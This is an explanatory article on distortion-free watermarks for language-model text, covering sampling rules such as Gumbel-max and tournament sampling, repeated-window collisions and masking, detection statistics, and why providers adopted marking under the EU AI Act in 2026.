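# What distortion-free watermarking guarantees do and do not promise

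## How text watermarks replace the model's random choices

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of text generated by a language model. Readers cannot see it, but anyone with a secret number called the watermark key can test for it and judge how likely the text is to have come from the model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have developed or adopted such watermarks for their chatbots, and European law is the main reason they spread in 2026. Some watermarks are "distortion-free", meaning they come with a proof that marking leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The scope of that proof depends on how a model turns probabilities into text.

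### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. Given the text so far, the neural network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A much simpler piece of software picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities for the next position.

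Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example opening "The weather today was cold and". A model might give "overcast" a probability of 0.5 as the next token, "grey" 0.3 and "damp" 0.2. To choose one, the software can lay these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "overcast" covers 0 to 0.5, "grey" 0.5 to 0.8 and "damp" 0.8 to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains that number, so a draw of 0.62 gives "grey". A second run with the same prompt may give "overcast", and every later word may then differ too.

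Developers can reshape the distribution before the draw. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, lists the usual settings. Temperature controls how random the output is. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the three probabilities above become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, "damp" drops out and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens instead.

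Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. They apply the watermark after temperature and truncation, and they define the model's distribution as the one those steps produce. Their guarantee that the distribution is "unchanged" therefore compares marked text with unmarked text at the same settings.

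### The three parts of a watermark

This kind of watermark doesn't change the neural network, only how each token is chosen from the network's output probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues divide the watermarking scheme into a seed generator, a sampling rule and a scoring function for the detector.

The seed generator replaces the ordinary random number generator. It feeds the key and the last few tokens of the text, called the context window, into a pseudorandom function (PRF). A PRF always gives the same output for the same key and input, but nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from truly random numbers. SynthID-Text used a window of four tokens in its published experiments. If each word in the weather example is one token, the window is "today was cold and", and the PRF turns it into a seed. One position later, the window is "was cold and grey", which yields a seed with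 no visible relation to the first. The generator builds seeds from the preceding words so that a detector can later recover them from the text.

The sampling rule uses the seed to choose the token. Common schemes derive a separate pseudorandom number for every token in the vocabulary and favour tokens with high numbers. This lets a detector work without the model's probabilities and the user's prompt, which it seldom has. It would need both if the rule replaced the random draw on the line from 0 to 1 with a single pseudorandom number, because it would have to know which stretch of the line belonged to which token. In the simplest case, several tokens are equally probable and the rule picks the one with the highest number, which looks like a uniformly random pick without the key. Where the probabilities differ, the rule has to weigh the numbers against them, and Gumbel-max sampling and tournament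 sampling are two ways to do so.

Given a text and the key, the detector moves the window along the text, recomputes the seed at each position and looks up the number assigned to the token there. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they average about one half in text written without the key. Their average is higher in watermarked text because the sampling rule tends to select tokens with high numbers.

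This signal can be strong. Suppose that at every position the model has two equally probable tokens, and the rule takes the one with the larger number. The larger of two such random numbers averages two thirds. Over 200 tokens, the average for unmarked text typically differs from one half by only about 0.02, so an average of two thirds is about eight standard deviations away and would almost never occur by chance.

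### Entropy, p-values and false positives

The calculation above assumed a real choice of token at every position. Entropy measures how much choice there is. For token probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, which is one bit for two equally probable tokens and zero when a single token is certain. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives the low-entropy example "The capital of Germany is". "Berlin" had a probability of about 99.9% and came up in 9,997 of his 10,000 draws. The entropy there is around a hundredth of a bit, so the position adds almost nothing to a watermark's signal. If only 20 of the 200 positions in the calculation offer a choice, the expected signal shrinks from eight standard deviations to less than one, and the detector cannot separate it from noise.

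In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues reliably detected their watermark in 35 tokens of text from LLaMA-7B, which is trained only to continue text. With Alpaca-7B, which is trained to follow instructions, they detected it in only about a quarter of responses, even though the median response was about 100 tokens long. This is probably because instruction-following models tend to be surer of the next token, which makes the watermark harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models also tend to have lower entropy, so better models may well be harder to watermark.

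A detector can report a p-value, the probability that a text without the watermark would score at least as high as the one under test. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate it by rescoring the text with fresh sets of random numbers and counting how often the score is at least as high as with the watermark's own numbers. Whoever runs the detector then chooses a threshold for flagging texts. A threshold of 0.01 should give a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector wrongly flags one unwatermarked text in a hundred. This holds only if the p-values are correct, which a proof about the quality of the generated text does not establish.

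A lower threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed watermarks. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for its watermark, textGrain, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI described detection rates as "substantially lower" on mathematics, where word choice is more constrained.

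### Red-green lists and distortion-free watermarks

Designers have used two methods to make text watermarks detectable. One, the red-green list watermark, changes the model's token probabilities. At each position, the seed splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before choosing one at random. The detector then counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, about a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text will be green by chance, so a much larger share suggests that the text is watermarked.

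When the model's probabilities are unequal, the red-green rule changes them even when averaged over all possible keys. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a random quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the bonus multiplies a green token's weight by 7.4 (a bonus of 2 on the logarithmic scale that models use for scores). If only the likelier token is green, its probability rises to 0.985. If only the other is green, it falls to 0.55. If both or neither are green, it stays at 0.9. Averaged over all keys, the likelier token's probability is about 0.85 instead of 0.9. A bigger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the probabilities more.

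A distortion-free watermark keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the source of the random numbers. Averaged over keys, a token with probability 0.9 still comes up 90% of the time. Anthropic describes Claude's watermark similarly, saying that the choice among words is still random but the randomness now comes from the key and the preceding words.

The second approach is slightly older. In November 2022, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a watermark he had worked out while on leave at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He proposed selecting each token with a cryptographic pseudorandom function instead of true randomness. He liked that the method only wraps around the neural network, because this made it possible to prove things about it. OpenAI already had a working prototype, built by the engineer Hendrik Kirchner, and a few hundred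 tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known red-green scheme in early 2023. Later that year, Kuditipudi and colleagues published their watermark in a paper with "distortion-free" in its title.

Researchers have not used "distortion-free" consistently. Kuditipudi and colleagues wrote that Aaronson's watermark, like Kirchenbauer's, systematically biases the model's output. Dathathri and colleagues classed Gumbel sampling, which grew out of Aaronson's proposal, as non-distortionary after adding a rule that switches the watermark off when a context window repeats. The two groups applied different standards. Dathathri and colleagues observed that earlier papers had used the term for several distinct properties, and ranked these properties from weakest to strongest.

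### Who marks text in 2026, and why

Google was the first to use a watermark of this type at scale. Its SynthID-Text was already marking responses in the Gemini chatbot when Dathathri and colleagues published their paper in October 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of the same method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now covers many Claude models, including older ones, and applies worldwide. People who run models on their own machines can also watermark the output. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, September 2026) presents a Gumbel-max watermark for that program. Once an operator configures it, vLLM applies it to each request unless the request disables it.

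OpenAI acted later and more cautiously, saying on 5 October 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union over the following weeks and that API customers anywhere could opt in. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* followed on 2 December with another distortion-free design.

The EU's AI Act explains the timing, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cite it as their reason for marking text. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the accompanying voluntary code combines signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks. Watermarking is the obvious technique for text because metadata is attached to a file and does little to identify a paragraph that someone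 copies into an email. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The duty also applies to companies outside Europe whose output reaches users there, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Neither company has opened its text detector to the general public. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI approves applicants case by case. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson says he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Ordinary users cannot easily examine the watermark themselves, so they rely heavily on the providers' assurances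 and the proofs behind them.

### Unchanged on average over what?

Anthropic explains its watermark with a game of Monopoly in which the players read their rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen place, instead of throwing a die. A single game played this way is as random as any other, but the comparison depends on the random starting place. If every game began at the same digit, all of them would have the same rolls, even though each would look fair to someone who watched only that game.

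The key corresponds to the starting place. Xiang Li, first author on the textGrain paper, gave a numerical example to 樊 (2026) for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, in the newspaper China Science Daily. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The watermark is unbiased in the sense that the chance averaged over all keys is still 50%, but under any one key it is either 70% or 30%.

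The claim that a watermark leaves the distribution unchanged is therefore about an average over keys. A proof can establish it for a single token, a whole response, or many responses taken together, and each of these claims is stronger than the one before. But a provider picks a key and generates many responses with it, so the guarantee matters to users to the extent that it still holds when the key is fixed.

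## The guarantee for a single token

*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the introductory example of a service that sells random bits. Each bit should be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The provider tosses a coin once to choose a secret key, 0 or 1, and then outputs that key for every request. A customer who asks for one bit gets a fair one. The per-token guarantee of a distortion-free watermark is the same, but applies to any distribution over a vocabulary.

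Fix the prompt, the text so far and the sampling settings, and write p for the model's distribution over the next token. Let F(p, k) be the distribution from which the software draws that token when the watermark key is k. The guarantee is

E_k[F(p, k)] = p, for every distribution p,

where E_k means the average over keys chosen uniformly at random. To check it for one token, take that token's probability under each possible key and average these numbers. The result must be the model's own probability. Only the key varies in this average. The guarantee has to hold for every p because the model produces a new distribution at every position. The red-green rule fails the test, since its average in the earlier example was about 0.85 where the model had 0.9.

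Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) state the guarantee in nearly this form in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. Dathathri and colleagues average over the seed instead of the key, which is equivalent for a single token because a random key produces a random seed. The proofs treat the seed as truly random. With a real pseudorandom function, the equality may not hold exactly, but nobody without the key can feasibly detect a departure from it.

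### Gumbel-max sampling

Gumbel-max sampling uses the key and the context window to give every token v in the vocabulary a number R_v between 0 and 1. It then outputs the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v. Raising a number below 1 to a large power makes it much smaller, so an improbable token needs an R_v very close to 1 to be chosen.

This rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The proof goes back to Aaronson and Kirchner, and *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives it in full in its account of Meta's watermark. The proof defines Z_v = −ln(R_v)/p_v. The logarithm of R_v^(1/p_v) is −Z_v, so the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) has the smallest Z_v. If R_v is uniform between 0 and 1, Z_v exceeds a value z when R_v is below e^(−p_v z), which happens with probability e^(−p_v z). Z_v therefore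 behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate of p_v, and the rule outputs the token whose alarm goes off first.

The chance that v's alarm goes off around time z, with all the others still silent, has density p_v e^(−p_v z) multiplied by e^(−p_u z) for every other token u. The exponents add up to −z because the probabilities sum to one, which leaves p_v e^(−z). Integrating over all times from zero to infinity gives

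P(chosen = v) = p_v.

The name comes from an equivalent version of the rule, which adds the noise −ln(−ln R_v) to ln p_v and picks the token with the largest sum. This noise follows a Gumbel distribution.

In the weather example, the probabilities are 0.5 for "overcast", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.2 for "damp". A seed might yield the numbers 0.30, 0.80 and 0.60.

| Token | p | R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
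| overcast | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| grey | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| damp | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

"Grey" wins. With fresh random numbers it would win 30% of the time.

The detector's usual score for a token is −ln(1 − R), which here is −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. On text written without the key, R is uniform and the score averages exactly 1. On watermarked text, the average depends on how probable the chosen token was. A formula in the proofs of Sander and colleagues gives 1.5 for a token of probability 0.5, about 1.92 for 0.3 and about 2.28 for 0.2, because a less likely token needs a higher number to be chosen. In the weather example, the average weighted by how often each token comes up is 1.78 per token. A token of probability 1 is chosen whatever its number is, so its score also averages 1.

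### Inverse transform and permute-reweight

Inverse transform sampling draws a token in the ordinary way, using the line from 0 to 1, but with a pseudorandom number u instead of a random one. The main step of Kuditipudi and colleagues' proof is that the rule outputs a token exactly when u falls in that token's stretch of the line, whose width is the token's probability.

The proof works for any order of the tokens along the line. Because the detector cannot determine where each stretch began, Kuditipudi and colleagues shuffle the vocabulary into a secret order that the detector also has. A larger u tends to select a token later in that order, so the detector can test for a correlation between u and the token's place in the order. In principle each position has its own shuffle, but their experiments used one shuffle throughout. The proof still applies because it averages over u alone.

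Sander and colleagues list inverse transform as equivalent to Gumbel-max. The two rules give the same token probabilities when averaged over keys, but for a given key they will often choose different tokens.

Permute-reweight, which Hu and colleagues introduced under the name γ-reweight, uses the key only to shuffle the tokens. The software lays their probabilities along a line from zero to one in the shuffled order, discards everything to the left of one half, and doubles what remains so that it sums to one. It then draws the token from this distribution with a true random number.

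Suppose the shuffled order is "overcast", "grey", "damp". "Overcast" fills the left half, so its probability falls to 0, and the probabilities of "grey" and "damp" double to 0.6 and 0.4. In the reverse order, "damp" and "grey" fill the left half, and "overcast" gets a probability of 1. Averaging the two cases gives the original probabilities of 0.5 for "overcast", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.2 for "damp".

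The same pairing of each order with its reverse proves the guarantee in general. Suppose that under some order a token has a of its probability in the left half and b in the right half, with a + b = p. It ends up with probability 2b. Reversing the order mirrors the line, so the two amounts swap sides and the token ends up with 2a. The average of 2b and 2a is a + b, which is p. Every order has a reverse and all orders are equally likely, so the average over all keys is also p.

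### Tournament sampling

In the simplest version of SynthID-Text's rule, the software uses true randomness to draw two candidate tokens independently from the model's distribution, which may be the same token. It uses the key and context window to give every token in the vocabulary a score g of 0 or 1, then picks the candidate with the higher score. If the scores are tied, it chooses between the candidates with a truly random coin toss.

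Averaged over keys, neither candidate is more likely to score higher, so the winner is equally likely to be the first draw or the second. Each draw has distribution p, so the winner does too. Token v wins if both draws are v, which has probability p_v², or if exactly one draw is v and it beats the other, which has probability 2p_v(1 − p_v) × ½. These probabilities sum to p_v.

It helps to see what one particular key does. Let G be the total probability of all tokens with a score of 1. Working through the possible pairs shows that the match changes a token's probability from p_v to

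p_v × (1 + g_v − G).

If only "grey" scores 1, then G is 0.3, and the probabilities become 0.35 for "overcast", 0.51 for "grey" and 0.14 for "damp". If the scores are reversed, the probabilities become 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26. The two cases average to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For any set of scores, the opposite set is equally likely and cancels its effect.

The full method has several layers. With eight candidates, for example, one set of scores decides four matches, a second set decides two matches between the winners, and a third set decides the final. The two finalists are independent draws from the distribution that the earlier layers produced, so the last layer preserves that distribution on average. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer, back to p. This requires each layer's scores to be independent of the others'. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025)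 proves by induction that stacking any number of unbiased rules with independent keys produces an unbiased rule.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. Running every match would require 2^30 candidates, about a billion, for each token. Software can instead apply a formula like the one above to the whole distribution, once per layer. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) uses this shortcut for a related watermark and restates the SynthID-Text theorems behind it. Those theorems cover matches between exactly two candidates, and the guarantee fails when matches have more than two.

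### What stays random when the key is fixed

All four rules pass the same test, but they behave differently once a provider has chosen a key. Dathathri and colleagues call a sampling rule deterministic if the same distribution and the same seed always lead to the same token. Gumbel-max and inverse transform are deterministic. In the worked example, the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.3, but under that key in that context its probability is 1. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a watermark as a collection of such fixed-key distributions, and for these two rules each one puts all its probability on a single token. The guarantee only constrains how often each distribution comes up across keys.

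The same token is guaranteed to be chosen again only if both the seed and the model's distribution repeat, as *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) points out. If the seed gives the same 0.30, 0.80 and 0.60 but the model's probabilities are now 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, "overcast" is chosen instead.

Permute-reweight keeps some true randomness because the software still draws from the half of the line it kept. Tournament sampling also keeps some, in drawing the candidates and breaking ties. *MirrorMark* (2026) gives this randomness as the reason SynthID-Text produces more varied text than Gumbel-max.

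Wu and colleagues use total variation to measure how far the fixed-key distribution is from the model's. Total variation is 1 minus the overlap between two distributions, where the overlap is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no tokens. Averaging this distance over keys gives the expected gap for a rule.

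For a deterministic rule this is easy to work out. If the key leads to token v, the overlap with the model's distribution is p_v, and this happens for a share p_v of all keys. The average overlap is therefore the sum of p_v², and the expected gap is

1 − Σp².

In the weather example this is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The sum Σp² is called the collision probability because it is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. So two ordinary draws would differ with probability 0.62, whereas the fixed key makes them agree.

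For permute-reweight, Wu and colleagues prove bounds on the expected gap instead of an exact value. If the most probable token has probability q, the expected gap is at least 0.5(1 − q). It is at most 0.5 when q is 0.5 or less, and at most 1 − q when q is larger. The weather example has only six possible orders, so one can also calculate its gap exactly. For a single tournament layer with scores of 0 and 1, the formula for the changed probabilities gives an expected gap of (1 − Σp²)/4.

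| Rule | Tokens still possible under one key | Expected gap | Weather example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | One | 1 − Σp² | 0.62 |
| Inverse transform | One | 1 − Σp² | 0.62 |
| Permute-reweight | Those in the kept half of the line | Between the bounds above | 0.43 |
| Tournament, one layer | All | (1 − Σp²)/4 | 0.16 |

The expected gap of any rule with the per-token guarantee is at most 1 − Σp². The smaller of two probabilities is never less than their product, so a token's average overlap is at least p_v times its average probability under the watermark. The guarantee makes that average probability p_v, so the average overlap is at least p_v². Deterministic rules reach this bound, so under a fixed key they are, on average, as far from the model as a distortion-free rule can be.

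The last row of the table makes tournament sampling look more random than it is in practice, because deployed versions have many layers and each layer tends to concentrate the distribution. In the weather example, one layer raises the collision probability from 0.38 to an average of 0.43. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* restates SynthID-Text theorems showing that a layer always raises this probability on average unless one token is already certain. When two tokens are equally probable, two draws without a watermark differ half the time. Applying the one-layer formula 30 times shows that, with the same key and context, they differ at most about one time in ten. A 30-layer tournament is still probabilistic, but at such a position it is much closer to Gumbel-max than that word suggests.

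### Why the gap is also the signal

A rule that satisfies the guarantee and also has a small gap under every fixed key would make the watermark harder to detect, because the detector depends on that gap.

A detector that has both the key and the model's probabilities can work out which token a deterministic rule would choose at a given position, and flag the text if that token is there. This test of a single token flags watermarked text every time. It also flags unwatermarked text whenever the writer happened to choose the same token, which for ordinary output of the model has an average probability of Σp², or 38% in the weather example. The two rates differ by 62 percentage points, the same 0.62 as before. For the other rules too, total variation is the largest difference between true-positive and false-positive rates that any test of one token can reach. Real detectors seldom have the probabilities,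 so they do worse and need many tokens.

Kuditipudi and colleagues derived the same quantity by studying detection. They analysed Gumbel-max with the simpler score −ln R, which is lower on watermarked text, and found that watermarking reduces its expected value by 1 − p when the chosen token has probability p. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, this reduction is again 1 − Σp². They call the average of 1 − p over a text its watermark potential. It was 0.67 for text from OPT-1.3B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.28 for the instruction-following Alpaca-7B, which fits their finding that Alpaca's responses were much harder to detect. They also proved that when the potential is close to zero, no detector can reliably separate text with a distortion-free watermark from ordinary text, however the key is designed.

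The gap is an upper bound on the signal, though, and a detector may use only part of it. Inverse transform has the same expected gap as Gumbel-max, yet in the experiments of Kuditipudi and colleagues it needed roughly two to three times as many tokens to reach a similar p-value. Its detector measures only a rough correlation between u and the token's place in the shuffled order.

At the other extreme, a rule could make the fixed-key distribution always equal the model's, so that F(p, k) = p for every key. Users would then get exactly the model's distribution under the provider's actual key, not only on average over keys. But the choice of token would no longer depend on the key, so watermarked text would score no higher with the right key than with a wrong one, and the detector could not identify it. Wu and colleagues use this fact to prove their impossibility theorem for many responses.

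## The guarantee for a whole response

Suppose a user asks a model to simulate two coin tosses, and it answers in the form "The coin landed on heads. The coin landed on tails." If each word is one token and the context window is four tokens long, the window before each result is "The coin landed on". The key is also the same, so the PRF returns the same seed both times, which is called a seed collision. If the model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 at each toss, Gumbel-max sampling picks the same result both times.

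| Two tosses | Ordinary sampling | Gumbel-max with a repeated window |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each toss on its own still passes the per-token test, because half of all keys give heads on it. But the keys that give heads on the first toss are the same ones that give heads on the second. Once the text contains "heads", the key must be one that gives heads after this window, so an average over all keys no longer gives the correct probabilities for the second toss.

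Permute-reweight gives the same table because, when two tokens are equally likely, the half of the line it keeps contains only one of them. A 30-layer tournament gives nearly the same table, with two different results at most about one time in ten.

### How repeated windows become loops

A repeated choice also tends to repeat the next window. After the second "heads", the window is "coin landed on heads", which has also occurred before, so the next token gets the same numbers as last time. The seeds now repeat those of the earlier passage, and only a change in the model's probabilities can break the sequence. These probabilities will differ somewhat on the second pass because the network takes the whole text into account, but a small difference often leaves the winning token unchanged.

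Ordinary sampling has many chances to diverge from a passage it has started to repeat. If the passage contains ten choices between two equally likely tokens, ordinary sampling reproduces it about once in a thousand tries. Gumbel-max reproduces it every time, provided the windows repeat and the probabilities stay the same. If the copied passage leads back to its own beginning, the text loops.

Kuditipudi and colleagues produced such loops by asking Alpaca-7B for 20 titles for a paper on watermarking, using Gumbel-max with a one-token window. The model tends to put the same token between list items, and that token determined how the next item began. One of their five lists is a single title repeated 20 times, and another has the same title from the fifth item onward. With four-token windows the repetition was much milder, though one list still contains the same title three times. Their hash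 added up the token numbers, so windows with the same tokens in a different order also collided, and a proper PRF would probably reduce the repetition somewhat. A red-green watermark with a one-token window looped much less noticeably. Kuditipudi and colleagues suspect this is because it still draws each token at random.

### When the guarantee holds

The per-response guarantee excludes this kind of distortion. It requires that, averaged over keys, the software produces every complete response y to a prompt x with the model's own probability:

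E_k[P(y | x, k)] = p(y | x), for every prompt x and response y.

Dathathri and colleagues call this single-sequence non-distortion, and Wu and colleagues call a watermark that has it weakly distortion-free. With Gumbel-max, it means a response the model would give one time in a million must be the output for one key in a million. In the coin example, no key produces "heads, tails".

The guarantee follows from the per-token guarantee if no seed repeats within the response. Take one particular response with tokens y₁ to yₙ. Let p_t be the model's distribution just before token t and r_t the seed at that point, so that the software draws from F(p_t, r_t). The probability of the whole response under one key is the product

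F(p₁, r₁)(y₁) × F(p₂, r₂)(y₂) × … × F(pₙ, rₙ)(yₙ).

Fixing the response also fixes every p_t and every context window, so only the seeds still vary with the key. If all the windows differ, the PRF's outputs behave like independent random numbers, so the average of the product of the per-token factors is the product of their averages. By the per-token guarantee, each factor's average is p_t(y_t), and multiplying these gives the model's probability for the whole response. Wu and colleagues state this as a general theorem.

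If two windows are the same, their factors are not independent. In the coin example, the factor for "heads" is 1 for half the keys and 0 for the rest. Both tosses have the same factor, so the average of the product is 1/2, while the product of the averages is 1/4.

The calculation applies to each response separately, so a response without repeated windows has exactly its original probability even if the software does nothing about collisions. Averaged over keys, the watermark therefore doesn't make a first repeat any more likely, but it can change the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The total variation distance between the watermarked and original distributions over responses is thus at most the probability that an unwatermarked response contains a repeated window. A repeat has no effect if the next token is certain anyway.

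### Masking repeated windows

The most common remedy is to switch the watermark off when a window repeats. In the version that Hu and colleagues introduced, as described in *BiMark* (2025), the software records the windows it has used, applies the watermark only at new ones, and samples normally at the rest. Dathathri and colleagues adopted this method under the name repeated context masking, and configured SynthID-Text in their experiments to have the per-response guarantee. According to *SOLO* (2026), both SynthID-Text and vLLM sample repeated windows within a response with true randomness and leave them out of the detector's score. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with four-token windows, and gives repetition loops as the reason.

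Masking makes the proof work for every response. At a masked position, the factor in the product is p_t(y_t) for every key, and the remaining factors all have different seeds. In the coin example, the key decides the first toss and true randomness decides the second, so all four outcomes have probability 1/4 again.

Masked positions carry no watermark, and Dathathri and colleagues list lower detectability and more computation among the drawbacks of the stronger guarantees. Within one response, the loss of detectability is small. Scoring the same token after the same window twice adds no new evidence, so a well-designed detector counts such a pair only once anyway. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* describes masking as removing low-quality positions, not useful signal. The loss matters more in highly repetitive text. If a form has the same label 20 times, only the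 answer after the first label can carry the watermark. Excerpts can also cause the detector to score unwatermarked tokens. If someone copies only the end of a response, the detector may treat a window as new even though the software had already used it earlier and so masked the position.

The record of windows usually covers a single response. Extending it across responses gives a stronger guarantee at a higher cost.

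### Seeds from token positions

A second approach is to compute the seed from the key and the token's position in the response. No position occurs twice, so the per-response guarantee holds even if the text is completely repetitive. Wu and colleagues classify the watermark that Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed in 2023 as an example of this approach.

If the random numbers depended only on position, the tenth token of every response would get the same ones. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes how the original scheme avoids this. It generates text without a watermark until the accumulated entropy passes a threshold, then uses that opening passage to seed the rest. The opening contains so much randomness that two responses are very unlikely to share it. The random numbers therefore vary between responses because of the opening, and within a response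 because of each token's position. This design is meant to provide a cryptographic guarantee that covers many responses.

The opening of each response is unmarked, so short answers may carry no watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that replacing any token in the seed passage breaks the watermark in the text that depends on it. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* adds that the scheme had not been validated experimentally and that slow generation might make it impractical.

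### A long list of random numbers

Kuditipudi and colleagues have the provider and the detector share a long list of random elements instead of computing seeds from the text. Each element contains enough numbers to choose one token. The software starts at a random place in the list and uses one element per token. If the list is at least as long as the response, the software never reuses an element, and the per-response guarantee holds exactly. Repeated phrases don't affect the guarantee, because the random numbers don't depend on the words. On the prompt for 20 paper titles, this version behaved like ordinary sampling.

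The length of the list sets a generation budget. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' algorithm, the software returns to the start of the list after reaching the end. With a list of 256 elements, token 257 gets the same numbers as token 1, and the proof no longer covers the response. Wu and colleagues describe a variant that switches to ordinary sampling instead. This keeps the guarantee for responses of any length but leaves tokens beyond the budget unmarked.

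Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend a fairly short list, such as 256 elements, and report that generating text longer than the list doesn't noticeably affect quality, though this isn't part of the proof. Many chatbot answers are longer than 256 tokens, so at this setting the exact guarantee would cover only the shorter ones.

A longer list makes detection slower, because the detector has to find where in the list the text began. It also weakens the signal slightly. Going from 64 to 4,096 elements required only 4 to 8 more tokens for the same statistical power with Gumbel-max, and 10 to 20 more with inverse transform. Computing the detector's score with a list of 10,000 took 2.2 seconds on a laptop for Gumbel-max and 0.004 seconds for inverse transform. Wu and colleagues put the maximum output of language models at 10,000 to a million tokens. Since the time grows in proportion to the list's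 length, a list of a million would take the Gumbel-max detector between three and four minutes per text on the same machine.

### Are repeats rare enough to ignore?

Sander and colleagues call TextSeal "theoretically distortion-free", meaning the per-token guarantee. They acknowledge that repeated windows violate the per-response guarantee and that masking restores it, but they left masking off in their main evaluations because repeats are "rare in practice" with windows of three or more tokens. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) also calls repeats rare at this length, but concludes that masking changes little, and it credits TextSeal with the per-response guarantee because of masking. Most of TextSeal's published quality results therefore come from a configuration without that guarantee.

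Sander and colleagues don't say how rare repeats are, and a low rate per token can still affect most responses. If 1% of positions had a repeated window, a 400-token response would contain four on average. Only about 2% of responses would have none, assuming repeats occur independently.

*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) reports that, with windows of two tokens, masking applied to 18.6% of tokens with Gumbel-max and 16.8% to 17.8% with other rules on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The paper interprets the difference as a tendency of Gumbel-max to produce repeated text even with masking. If the masking worked as intended, the proof rules out such a difference on average over keys, so it must come from the particular keys used or from chance. Rates for windows of three or four tokens would be lower, but these figures don't show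 by how much.

An estimate by Kuditipudi and colleagues suggests that a window of three or four tokens may be too short. They calculate that a window needs about ln(N)/h tokens to make repeats negligible, where N is the number of tokens generated and h is the average entropy per token, measured with natural logarithms. Alpaca-7B had an h of about 0.7, so even one 100-token response would need a window of about seven tokens. But longer windows make the watermark easier to remove, because each edited token changes more seeds. With a window of four, replacing 20% of the tokens is enough to evade detection.

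The best evidence on three-token windows comes from an experiment by Sander and colleagues, in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems for training another model. They kept only solutions that were complete, correct and free of long repeated passages. The pass rate was 48.0% without a watermark, 48.2% with SynthID-Text and 47.0% with TextSeal, but only 39.8% with single-key Gumbel-max. The Gumbel-max solutions that passed were also much shorter, at about 2,400 tokens compared with 3,300 to 3,500 for the other methods. Sander and colleagues attribute this to repetition loops, which the filter removed. Because the other two watermarks had pass rates close to that of unwatermarked text, the loops seem to be mainly a problem for fully deterministic sampling. Still, repeats were clearly common enough to matter in long mathematical reasoning.

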